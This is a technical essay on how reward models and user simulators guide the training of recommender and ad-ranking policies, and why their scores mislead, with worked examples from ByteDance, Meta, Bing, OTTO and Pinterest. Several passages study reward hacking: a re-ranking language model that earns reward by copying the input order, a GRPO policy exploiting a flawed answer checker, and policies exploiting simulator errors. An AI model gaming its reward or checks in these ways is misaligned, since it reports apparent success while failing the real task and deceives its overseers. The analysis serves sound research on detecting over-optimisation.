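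A reward model takes a slate in display order and gives it separate scores for clicks, orders and GMV. It learns from slates that users saw. For the click score, a slate with any clicks is a positive example, weighted by its number of clicks. The order score works the same way, and the GMV score weights slates with sales by their GMV, up to a cap. Cheng and colleagues use the scores only to compare slates, not as forecasts of clicks or revenue.

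One of the reward model's inputs is the production ranker's score for each item. When the team removed this input, the model's AUC fell by 4.3% for clicks, 7.7% for orders and 5.6% for GMV. The reward model therefore relies heavily on a ranker that has its own exposure bias, and may repeat the ranker's mistakes.

A separate model predicts whether a buyer will purchase again within 14 days, which is still a short period for judging lasting value. It trains separately because its labels arrive two weeks late. For each item, the software multiplies the probability of a click, the probability that the click leads to a purchase, and the probability that the purchase leads to another. It then adds up the products over the slate:

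R_ltv = sum over items of pCTR × pCVR × pREP

An item with probabilities of 5%, 4% and 20% adds 0.0004. Adding up the items assumes that a user takes at most one of them. This is nearly true here, since 98.3% of logged slates have at most one click and 99.99% have at most one purchase. The first two probabilities come from the main reward model, so an overestimate of clicks can raise the repurchase score as well as the click score.

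### Three models and a small penalty

The deployed system uses three copies of the main reward model, with different starting weights and different batches of training data. For each of the three objectives, the reward is the mean of their scores, μ, minus a small multiple of their standard deviation, σ:

R = μ − 0.01σ

The penalty is meant to discount slates on which the models disagree, but it is tiny. Suppose the three models give a slate GMV scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7. The mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the penalty is 0.003. Averaging lowers the score by 0.4 compared with using only the third model, which is more than a hundred times the penalty. The penalty can change the order of two slates only if their means are almost equal.

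The software then rescales each objective across the 32 slates for a request, so that the worst slate gets 0 and the best gets 1, and raises any score below 0.0001 to that value. It combines clicks, orders, GMV and repurchases in a weighted geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any one of them more than an ordinary average does. Cheng and colleagues don't publish the weights, but if they were equal, a slate that scores 0.9 on three objectives and 0.1 on the fourth would have an ordinary average of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.52. A slate that scores 0.65 on all four would get 0.65 either way, so it would rank above the first slate only under the geometric mean.

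Rescaling can also magnify noise. The slate with the lowest score on an objective gets a rescaled score of 0.0001 even if the 32 slates hardly differ on it. With equal weights, that score alone cuts the slate's combined reward by 90%.

Finally, the software standardises the combined reward within the group, as GRPO does, and adds one tenth of a separately standardised score for business preferences such as variety and exposure for new items. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to what it was before reinforcement learning. When the team instead added the business score directly to the reward, rule violations rose late in training. RecGPT-V2's summed reward had a similar problem, with accuracy falling late in training.

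### What logged slates can test

The reward model does well on logged slates. Its AUC is 0.816 for clicks and 0.898 for orders, compared with 0.811 and 0.897 for RankFormer, an existing model that also scores whole lists. Its predicted clicks match the observed total, with a calibration ratio of 1.00, compared with 1.09 for a version that adds up separate predictions for each item.

The team also tested how changes to logged slates affected the reward model's scores. Swapping the first item with one near the end lowered the GMV score by 0.157, compared with about 0.01 for models that add up item scores. Replacing five items with others from the same categories lowered it by 0.021, compared with less than 0.002 for those models. The reward model therefore responds to the order and make-up of a slate.

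None of these results shows that the model scores new slates correctly. The AUC and calibration figures cover only slates that the old system showed. As with MARS, they don't measure how well the model ranks different slates for the same person, which is what training requires. The calibration ratio covers only total clicks, so errors for particular users could cancel out. It also doesn't apply to the scores used in training, which are transformed model outputs.

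The altered slates have no recorded outcomes, because nobody saw them. Moving the best item to the end might reduce sales by as much as the model predicts, or by much less. The model learned from pages on which the old system usually put promising items near the top, so it may attribute some sales to position when the items themselves caused them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures the model's sensitivity rather than its accuracy.

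### Two rewards in one live test

The live test had a control group on the old system and two groups on the new one, one with a policy trained using a single reward model and the other with a policy trained using the three-model ensemble. The offline figure is the percentage change in average GMV score from the logged slates to the policy's slates.

| Reward used in training | Offline GMV score | Live GMV per user |
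|---|---|---|
| Single model | +33.70% | +1.41% |
| Three models with penalty | +28.70% | +2.63% |

The single-model policy led the other policy by 5 percentage points on simulated GMV, but its live gain was only about half as large as the other policy's. Choosing between them on simulated GMV would therefore have meant picking the worse one.

Both live gains are statistically significant against the control, but Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the two policies differed significantly from each other. The 1.41% gain is significant, so its margin of error must be below 1.41 points. If all three groups were the same size, the 1.22-point difference between the policies has roughly the same margin, which could be larger than the difference. The offline lead is also uncertain, because the ensemble policy's daily figures had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over only three days.

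Cheng and colleagues say the reversal is consistent with errors in the reward, possibly including over-optimisation, but they don't claim to have identified the cause. The offline GMV score and live GMV per user are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the fidelity gap. The two rewards also differ in several ways, because the ensemble averages its models' predictions, applies the penalty and trains its members on different data. A third group, using a recommender trained on the average without the penalty, would have separated the penalty's effect from the rest. The penalty is so small that it probably contributed very little.

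Showing over-optimisation would also require live results from several points in the same training run, but there is only one for each reward. The single model might have been a worse guide from the start.

The published definition doesn't specify which model produced the offline scores. If each policy was scored by the reward it had trained on, the single model may have overrated its own policy more than the other reward did. If the same model scored both policies, the reversal is harder to explain as noise in one model.

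The simulated reward was useful, although it ranked the two versions in the wrong order. In a week-long test, the ensemble version raised GMV per user by 2.63%, advertiser value by 2.06% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%, all statistically significant, and cut page-assembly delay by 13%. Even the single-model version beat a mature production system.

It is unknown how much of the live gain came from reinforcement learning, because no live group used the policy as it was before that training. Offline, reinforcement learning raised the policy's GMV score from 4.0% below that of the logged slates to 28.7% above it. The team also chose its training method partly on offline scores, where its own method gained 28.7% on GMV and ordinary GRPO gained 20.6%. That 8-point lead isn't much bigger than the 5-point lead that reversed in the live test.

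### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Fan and colleagues' two equal ads are an example. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

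The same calculation works for 32 slates whose true values differ. Suppose those values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 32 standard normal draws averages about 2.07, so the winning score averages 2.07 × √2, or about 2.93.

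Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the part of a score that is real. When the means are zero and both distributions are normal, the expected true value is

score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value averages 1.46 and the rest of its score is error. That is still much better than choosing at random, which would average 0, but choosing with a perfect reward model would average 2.07.

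Averaging three models with independent errors reduces the error variance to one third. Averaging helps less if the models share some of their errors. If any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is c + (1 − c)/3 times that of a single model's error.

| Reward | Error variance | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
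| Three models, independent errors | 0.33 | 2.39 | 1.79 |
| Three models, error correlation 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| Three models, identical errors | 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 |

With independent errors, the single model scores its winner higher than the ensemble scores its own, but the ensemble's winner is worth more. ByteDance's test had the same pattern, so noise in the single model is a plausible explanation, though the example doesn't rule out the others. The example also covers only one choice among fixed slates, whereas training repeatedly makes high-scoring slates more likely and then samples new ones.

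The ByteDance models probably share many errors because they have the same design, learn from logs produced by the same old system and use the same ranker's scores. If that ranker overrates livestreams, all three models may overrate them too. Their average would then be too high, and a disagreement penalty wouldn't catch the mistake because the models would agree. Adding more models wouldn't solve this. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can't reduce the error variance below half that of a single model. Cheng and colleagues note that the ensemble doesn't correct shared bias.

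Smith and Winkler's remedy is to reduce each estimate according to its uncertainty, a Bayesian adjustment they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the single-model example, this would halve every score, which would correct the forecast but wouldn't change which slate scores highest. It wouldn't change the group-relative advantages either, because standardising removes a common scale factor.

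The adjustment affects training only when some slates' scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose one slate scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 1.6 with an error variance of one third. Their adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second slate now ranks higher. Disagreement between the reward models could help identify the uncertain scores, but a penalty of 0.01 standard deviations would almost never reverse a lead as large as the original 0.4.

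The size of the problem can also change during training. In a 2007 correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the winner's expected shortfall decreases as the true values move further apart. If training makes a policy's 32 slates nearly equal in value, noise may largely decide which one wins. In the single-model example, if the variance of the true values fell from 1 to 0.25 and the errors stayed the same, only a fifth of the winning score would reflect true value.

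### How extra optimisation can do harm

Noise of this kind makes gains smaller than predicted but doesn't turn them into losses. In the example, a slate with a higher score always has a higher expected true value. Further optimisation does harm only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as growing as the policy moves away from familiar outputs. Suppose the old system never put more than two livestreams on a page, and pages with two sold more than pages with one. A reward model might predict that eight would sell even more, when they would actually drive shoppers away.

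Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

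They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and the constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading as the policy moves away. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

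For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 32 answers gives a true reward of 1.08. The true reward peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then checked it at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty reduced how far the policy drifted, but at any given distance the gold reward was no better than without the penalty, so its effect was like stopping training early. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds for OneTrans-GSR, its KL term limits how far the policy can exploit the reward models but doesn't make them more accurate.

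Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve from reinforcement learning to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy trained on a learned model's grades for reasoning steps quickly got higher grades, but its rate of correct answers hardly changed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more extreme case with GRPO. The share of answers that an imperfect checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled answers, but the policy didn't have to discover the flaw, because 56.2% of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong.

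Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, as in the example with 32 slates. A policy learns about them from M pairwise comparisons and may move a KL distance of at most K from its starting point. Its expected gain can't exceed

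σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. More data does raise it, but slowly: with p at 0.5, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 41%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

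### Would the curves fit a recommender?

The curves predict that a recommender's live results will rise, peak and then fall as it moves away from its starting policy. Testing this would require saving the policy at several KL distances in one training run and deploying all the versions at the same time, since demand and stock change from week to week. GPR's five launches don't test this because each changed the system, and OneTrans-GSR has only one live result per reward.

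Even if the shape is right, α and β will probably differ. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on pairs of answers generated by the policy and labelled by the same gold model that later measured success. A recommender's reward model is trained on items that an earlier system selected. Aouad and colleagues also assume that whoever selects the pairs has no information about their rewards. A production ranker violates this assumption because it is designed to show only good items. A billion logged impressions may therefore provide less information about unusual slates than far fewer random ones would.

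A slate policy also has less freedom than a language model. OneTrans-GSR can choose only from candidates that earlier stages selected, and rules exclude some of those. This should limit the worst outcomes, but many unfamiliar slates remain, because ten positions can be filled from 100 candidates in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways.

Regularly retraining the reward model could delay the decline. Gao and colleagues estimate that refreshing it k times during training adds βd × log k to the final reward, if α and β stay the same and the distances covered between refreshes add up. They assume new feedback on the current policy's outputs, so a recommender would benefit only if its policy had gone live between refreshes.

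### Copying the input order

A policy can also exploit a reward that contains no statistical error. In *Generative Reasoning Re-ranker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called GR2 to reason about a ranked list of items and improve its order. Software could check the rewards against a rule or a recorded outcome, but the model learned to earn reward by leaving the items in their original order. *Generative Reasoning Re-ranker (GR2)*, a reader's summary of the work, attributes this to the reward for correct formatting, which a copied list can earn.

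In an invented example, a valid list earns 1 point, moving the clicked item up adds 1, and moving it down subtracts 1. Copying the list always earns 1 point. If the policy's attempts to improve the order move the clicked item down slightly more often than up, they earn less than 1 point on average, so training favours copying. Liang and colleagues addressed this by making the reward conditional. In the example, the point for a valid list could depend on the clicked item moving up, so copying would earn nothing.

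The safeguards in OneTrans-GSR wouldn't have prevented this copying. Three copies of the same rule always give the same score, so averaging them changes nothing and there is no disagreement to penalise. A KL penalty could encourage copying if the starting policy already tended to preserve the input order. But copying is easy to detect by comparing each output with its input, and it would do little damage live, because users would see the list they would have seen anyway. The single-model policy at ByteDance was harder to judge from offline data, because its slates were new and its simulated GMV was higher.

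## UserArena and ad replay: checking simulators against live experiments

A company can check a simulator against an A/B test it has already run by simulating the same two policies and comparing the predicted difference with the one measured live. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight simulators of online shoppers. Tencent hasn't published such a comparison for GPR.

### Simulating a finished A/B test

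UserArena contains 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of a large Asian e-commerce platform. Its software rebuilds the platform's feed and product pages, and a language model simulates the shopper. At each step the model receives the current page and selects one of 13 actions, such as scrolling, opening a product, buying it or leaving.

The team's own simulator is trained with On-Policy Trajectory Distillation (OPTD). A teacher model is given a summary of what a real shopper wanted over the whole session, with specific products and outcomes removed. A student model, which is not given the summary, writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every word. This should make the simulated shopper consistent over a long visit, as well as accurate about the next click.

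For the live comparison, the team took two ranking policies that the platform had already tested on real users. Every simulator got the same fixed catalogue and the same 10,000 users, half on each policy. The metric was the click-through rate, counted as clicks divided by the number of times items were shown. The effect ratio is then

effect ratio = simulated (new policy − old policy) / live (new policy − old policy)

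A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means the simulator showed no effect, and a negative ratio means it ranked the wrong policy higher. The effect error is the distance from 1, so ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 both have an error of 0.3.

The first five simulators in the table were trained on shopping data. Next-action accuracy is the share of real users' next actions that a simulator predicted exactly, averaged over action types other than scrolling.

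| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Effect ratio | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.191 | 0.809 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0% | 0.162 | 0.838 |
| AlignUSER | 25.0% | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without shopping training | not reported | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| GPT-6-Sol | not reported | 1.576 | 0.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | not reported | 2.154 | 1.154 |

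OPTD came closest, reproducing 71% of the live effect. Customer-R1 was within one percentage point of OPTD on accuracy but reproduced only about a quarter as much of the effect as OPTD did. Customer-R1 also matched real users' overall click rate much better than STA did, yet STA responded more realistically to the change of policy. This can happen because a simulator can match the overall click rate even if its clicks don't depend on what is on the page. For example, a simulated shopper that clicks on one item in twenty at random would match a 5% click rate but would show no difference between ranking policies.

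The two general-purpose models from OpenAI, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overreacted. Luna ranks last on effect error, behind a Qwen model that barely responded to the change. That ranking makes sense for forecasting but not necessarily for training. If Luna doubled every difference between candidates, GRPO would remove the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation. A simulator with a ratio of −0.1 would also rank above Luna on effect error (1.1 against 1.154), even though it would score the worse policy higher.

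### What one pair of policies leaves open

All eight ratios are positive, so every simulator agreed with the live test about which policy got the higher click rate. For the ratios of 0.004 and 0.020, the agreement could easily be luck.

It's hard to say how much luck affected the others, because Zhao and colleagues publish neither the size of the live effect nor confidence intervals. If each policy is tested on 5,000 simulated users, who each see 50 items and click on 5% of them, the difference in click rates has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points, even if every click is independent. If the live effect was half a percentage point, OPTD's ratio has a margin of error of about 0.24, and its lead over the other trained simulators is probably real. If the live effect was a tenth of a point, the margin is about 1.2, and the test can't distinguish OPTD from GPT-6-Sol or from a simulator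 that showed no effect.

One pair also can't show whether the ratio stays the same for other changes. Suppose policy A raises live clicks by 1.0% and policy B by 0.8%. A simulator with a ratio of 0.7 for both predicts gains of 0.70% and 0.56% and correctly ranks A first. If its ratio is 0.7 for A but 1.2 for B, it predicts 0.70% and 0.96% and wrongly ranks B first. For choosing between policies, a stable ratio matters more than one close to 1. A simulator that always predicted a fifth of the true effect would rank policies correctly, provided it ran on enough users to detect the smaller differences.

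### Re-running Bing's auctions

An older approach keeps the real serving software and simulates only the users' clicks. Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Genie*, describe a system of this kind for the ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where it ran more than 10,000 tuning jobs a year. To test a new setting, Genie does the following for each logged search:

1. It rebuilds the original inputs, including the query, the available ads, their bids and the possible page layouts.
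2. It changes the setting and runs Bing's own auction code, which produces a new page with new positions and prices.
3. A click model trained on the log estimates the probability of a click on each ad in its new position.
4. It calculates revenue, clicks and other totals, and restores the inputs for the next setting.

The second step needs no prediction about people, because the auction code computes the price correctly however unusual the auction rule is. In the usual form of this auction, each ad's score is its bid times its quality, and the winning advertiser pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the winning ad has a bid of $2 and a quality of 5%, for a score of 0.10, and the runner-up scores 0.09. The price per click is 0.09 / 0.05 = $1.80. If a new rule excludes the runner-up and the next ad scores 0.06, the price falls to $1.20.

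Genie correctly replayed more than 99% of the logged requests that it could convert. Like the repeated runs in the MARS sandbox, this checks that the software works, not how well it simulates users. Bayir and colleagues also tuned several settings jointly in Genie and tested the best combination live against the existing settings for three days. Main-line impression yield tracks how many ads appear in the main part of the results page, and click yield tracks how many clicks the ads get per search.

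| Source of the estimate | Main-line impression yield | Click yield |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | +4.74% | +0.14% |
| Genie, log from the same days | +5.13% | +0.07% |
| Genie, log from the previous week | +5.33% | +0.04% |

By UserArena's measure, Genie's effect ratio for the number of ads was 1.08 with the fresh log and 1.12 with the older one. For clicks, it was 0.50 and 0.29. This difference is expected, because the auction code largely determines the number of ads, while simulated clicks depend on a model of people. But the live change in clicks was so small that the error may just be noise.

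In another comparison, Genie's predicted changes in revenue per thousand searches differed from the live changes by an average of 1.16 percentage points over five rounds of tuning. With logs from the same period as the live test, the average error was 0.88 points. Errors that large would hide gains of less than 1%, like those from GPR's later launches.

Genie holds the advertisers' bids and the users' searches fixed. Bayir and colleagues warn that it works poorly when new settings are far from the current ones, because the click model then gets inputs unlike those in its training data. This is more of a problem for reinforcement learning than for routine tuning, because reinforcement learning can move far from the current settings unless a penalty keeps it close.

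### Reweighting the log

Another way to evaluate a policy offline is to use only real outcomes but count some of them more than others, as Huang and colleagues did with ratings. In inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the estimated value of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here xᵢ is a logged request, aᵢ is the ad the user saw, rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and π₀ is the old system. The propensity π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old system would show that ad for that request.

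Suppose the old system showed a tent ad on 10% of requests and a shoe ad on the rest, and the new system would show each ad on half of requests. A log of 1,000 requests contains 4 clicks from 100 tent impressions and 18 clicks from 900 shoe impressions. Each tent click counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each shoe click counts 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times. The total is 20 + 10 = 30 clicks, so the new system's estimated click rate is 3%. This is correct because it is the average of the tent ad's 4% click rate and the shoe ad's 2%.

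The formula needs propensities, which large ad systems usually don't have. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Beyond IPS*, drawing on their work at Meta. After the ranker scores the ads, auctions, targeting, caching and business rules all affect which one appears, and nobody logs the combined probability. Many rankers are also deterministic, so the ads they pass over have a propensity of zero and no record to reweight.

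The alternative, the direct method, trains a reward model on the log, has the new policy choose an ad for each logged request, and averages the predicted rewards. Most of the systems in the earlier sections compute their simulated reward in much the same way. The method needs no propensities, but its reward model has to predict rewards for the new policy's ads after training on ads the old system chose.

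Malmir and colleagues reduce this mismatch by giving more weight to the logged impressions that the new policies would also produce:

1. Each candidate policy chooses ads for the logged requests.
2. A classifier learns to guess which policy chose a given ad for a given user, with the old system as one of the possible answers.
3. For each logged impression, the software divides the classifier's probability for a candidate by its probability for the old system. This ratio estimates how much more often the candidate would produce the impression.
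4. The average of the ratios over all the candidates, up to a cap, becomes the impression's weight in training the reward model.

Suppose the classifier gives the old system 20% and each of two candidates 40% for a logged tent impression. Both ratios are 2, so the weight is 2. For a shoe impression, it gives the old system 80% and each candidate 10%, so the weight is 0.125. The tent impression counts 16 times as much as the shoe impression. Like IPS, the method can't account for ads that the old system never showed.

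The team also tested a doubly robust version, which corrects the direct method with real outcomes:

corrected estimate = direct estimate + (1/m) × sum over i of wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)

Here m is the number of logged impressions in the evaluation data, r̂ᵢ is the reward model's prediction for impression i, and wᵢ is the candidate's ratio for that impression. If the model overestimates clicks on the logged ads that the candidate favours, the correction is negative.

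### Choosing among live policies

Malmir and colleagues first tested the estimators on invented users and ads, where they could calculate every policy's true value. In each of 350 trials, the estimators had to pick the best of up to six candidate policies. Where the candidates' ads overlapped least with the log, the unweighted direct method picked the best candidate 67% of the time and the weighted version 81%. Adding the doubly robust correction to the weighted version raised its rate to 90%. IPS, which used the classifier's ratios in place of real propensities, was right 60% of the time. With high overlap, the direct method was right 96% of the time without the weights and 98% with them.

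This setting was easier than a real ad system because the log recorded each impression's exact expected reward rather than whether the user clicked, and no later stage interfered with the policy's choice. In *A Simulation Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Models*, Qiao, Malmir and colleagues (2025) had also found that a doubly robust estimator with reweighted training was the most accurate, again using invented ads.

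The production test used five candidates that had each served real traffic at Meta, so their live click rates were known. The team repeated the estimates on 50 random samples of the data. The table's average errors are calculated from the published figures for each candidate and exclude the old system, on which IPS and the doubly robust methods have no error by construction.

| Method | Picked the best candidate | Average error in click rate |
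|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated ratios | 24% | 5.0% |
| Direct method | 36% | 14.0% |
| Direct method, weighted | 40% | 11.5% |
| Doubly robust | 38% | 2.3% |
| Doubly robust, weighted | 44% | 2.5% |

Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time, and IPS did hardly better, although it estimated the click rates more accurately than either direct method. Its errors were about 2% for two of the candidates and about 7% for the other three, and uneven errors change the order. The weighted direct method was wrong by 11% to 12% on all five, but if those errors mostly went in the same direction, they would largely cancel in a comparison.

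The improvement from weighting is small. For the direct method, the difference between 40% and 36% is two samples out of 50, all drawn from the same data. The candidates were also nearly tied. The weighted method's top two differed by 0.15% on average, and their order flipped in 24 of the 50 samples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that this choice needed a live test.

They also propose a rule for when to run one. The cold-start share is the share of a candidate's impressions that the old system would almost never have produced. Their bound on the error of the direct method has three parts:

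error ≤ error on familiar impressions + maximum reward × cold-start share + sampling error

More data can shrink the first and third parts but not the second. With unlimited data, the loss from picking the wrong candidate is therefore at most twice the maximum reward times the largest cold-start share. If that bound is more than the company can accept, it should run an A/B test.

The rule would send almost everything to an A/B test. Even in the high-overlap trials, the estimated cold-start share averaged 12%. Since the maximum reward is 1, the guarantee allows a loss of at least 0.24, which is more than the average reward of a randomly chosen ad in those trials (0.15). The weighted direct method's actual average loss was below 0.0001. The bound is so loose because it allows for the model being completely wrong about every unfamiliar ad.

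### Five policies for the price of one

A fair test of a simulator needs more than two policies, but each live policy normally needs its own trained model. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a single model to test five policies at OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained a recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then split the site's users into five random groups and gave each group a different balance. The test covered two weeks in 2024 and about 26.5 million impressions.

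The two researchers compared the live results with offline metrics for the same five settings. Recall@20 is the share of users' next clicks that were among the model's top 20 items. A setting with 1% higher recall had about 0.9% more clicks per impression (95% interval 0.87% to 0.93%), but its conversion rate after a click was about 0.2% lower. Recall on logged clicks therefore predicted live clicks well, but higher recall went with a lower conversion rate. To predict units sold, they had to multiply recall by a second metric, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order.

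The narrow intervals make these results look more general than the evidence supports. The regressions used millions of impressions, but each offline metric took only five values, all from one model with one adjustable balance. A model with a different design might not fit the same line. Checking this would require past A/B tests of different kinds of change, each with an offline prediction recorded before the test.

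OTTO's design would work well for testing simulators. A company could run all five settings in the simulator and live at the same time, then compare the order and sizes of the effects. A random guess would get the order right only one time in 120.

### Five tests of increasing difficulty

The comparisons in this section and the earlier ones ask different things of a simulator. In rough order of difficulty, with an example of how a simulator can pass each of the first four and fail the next, they are:

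1. **Accuracy on logged items.** The invented bookshop's ranker was accurate for people who already read poetry, but it got the sign wrong when the policy recommended poetry to everyone.
2. **The right sign.** Both of ByteDance's reward scorers correctly predicted that the new policy would beat the old system, but the policy with the higher simulated reward had the smaller live gain.
3. **The right order of several policies.** A simulator that shrank every effect to a fifth, roughly as Customer-R1 did with its one pair, would order any number of policies correctly. But it would show a 2% gain as 0.4%, and the company might decide that the change wasn't worth its computing costs.
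4. **The right size of effect.** A simulator can predict the results of every past A/B test almost exactly and still be badly wrong about a kind of ad that none of the tested policies showed often.
5. **All of these for policies trained against the simulator.** Such a policy may show that kind of ad all the time.

A simulator can be useful without passing every test. GRPO removes the scale of the reward, so simulated effect sizes need to be accurate mainly when the reward combines several components, such as revenue and clicks.

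### Why training is the hardest test

Let e(z) be the simulator's error on impression z, meaning the predicted reward minus the true one. If the metric is an average over impressions, a policy's fidelity gap is

S − M = sum over z of P(z) × e(z)

where P(z) is the share of the policy's impressions that are z. A comparison with past A/B tests checks this sum for the shares that past policies produced. Training changes the shares, and it raises them most where the predicted reward is high, which includes the places where e(z) is large and positive.

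Suppose a simulator correctly predicts an eCPM of $20 for ordinary ads but predicts $60 for online quiz ads, whose true eCPM is $10. Quiz ads make up 0.1% of impressions under the current policy, so the simulator predicts an average eCPM of $20.04, while the live figure is $19.99. If quiz ads made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of impressions in all the company's past experiments, the simulator's predicted effects were all off by less than 0.4% of revenue, and it passed the fourth test.

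Now a policy trains against this simulator until it shows quiz ads on 30% of requests. Simulated eCPM rises to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = $32, while live eCPM falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = $17. The simulator hasn't changed, but the error that overstated eCPM by five cents now overstates it by $15. Checking the simulator against more past experiments would have revealed the problem only if one of them had shown a lot of quiz ads.

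There is some live evidence on the fifth test. Engineers chose Genie's tuned settings for their simulated results, which is a mild case of optimising against a simulator, and Genie's prediction for the number of ads was within about 12%. But Bayir and colleagues consider a search over more than 15 to 20 parameters very large, and a neural network has far more, so training has much more room to find the simulator's errors. RecoMind's simulator correctly predicted the directions of the live effects of a policy trained in it, but not their sizes. Virtual Taobao's team got better live results by penalising unusual actions.

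The result of a live test may not hold after further training, because the policy changes again. Malmir and colleagues' classifier could provide a warning between live tests, although they didn't use it this way. After every few thousand updates, engineers could train it to distinguish the policy's choices from the logged ones, then check what share of the policy's choices the old system would almost never have made. In the quiz example, that share would rise to about 30% long before anyone saw the revenue figures. A high share would show that the log contained little evidence about those ads, but it wouldn't prove that the simulator was wrong about them.

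The classifier can also make the policies appear to overlap more than they do. When Malmir and colleagues hid the ads' features from it in their synthetic data, it could no longer distinguish the policies. Its weights became equal, and the standard measure of overlap rose from 59% to 100%, although the policies were as different as before. The same error would occur with a classifier that couldn't identify a quiz ad.

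## Pinterest's ad ranking: what changes when revenue is the reward

A simulator that forecast revenue perfectly would still train a policy to maximise revenue, regardless of the effect on users and advertisers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several rewards for the same kind of ad-ranking policy at Pinterest. One reward was revenue alone, and the others added predicted clicks or conversions to revenue.

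### What the policy sets

Pinterest ranks ads by a utility score, which adds what an ad should earn to what users should get from it:

U = p(paid-for action) × bid + w₁ × p(engagement₁) + w₂ × p(engagement₂) + …

The first term is estimated revenue. The other terms are the predicted probabilities of actions such as a click, a conversion or a long click, where the user stays on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds. An ad whose estimated revenue is below a reserve price, b, scores zero however engaging it is.

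Managers traditionally chose one set of weights and a reserve price for everyone. The new policy, DRL-PUT, chooses them for each request, much as MARS chooses pipeline settings at Taobao. Its inputs are the user's profile, past activity on and off Pinterest, and context such as the time and country, but not the competing ads or the advertisers' remaining budgets. The policy can have ten or more numbers to set, so the team sorted them into three groups and allowed each group ten possible values, which leaves 1,000 settings.

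To collect training data, the live system uses a random setting on at most 0.5% of requests and shows the ad that wins. The policy then learns from these records by REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, with the loss

L = −(1/B) × sum over i of rᵢ × log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here B is the number of requests in a batch, sᵢ is the policy's input for request i, aᵢ is the random setting and rᵢ is the reward. Because the logged settings are uniformly random, the loss is lowest when the policy gives each setting a probability proportional to its average reward. With two settings and average rewards of 0.012 and 0.010, the policy would give them probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the live system would always use the first. Among 1,000 settings, many averages will be nearly equal, so small errors in the reward can change which setting the live system uses.

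### Predicted rewards for ads that users saw

The reward resembles the utility score:

r = estimated revenue + α × p(click) + β × p(long click) + γ × p(conversion)

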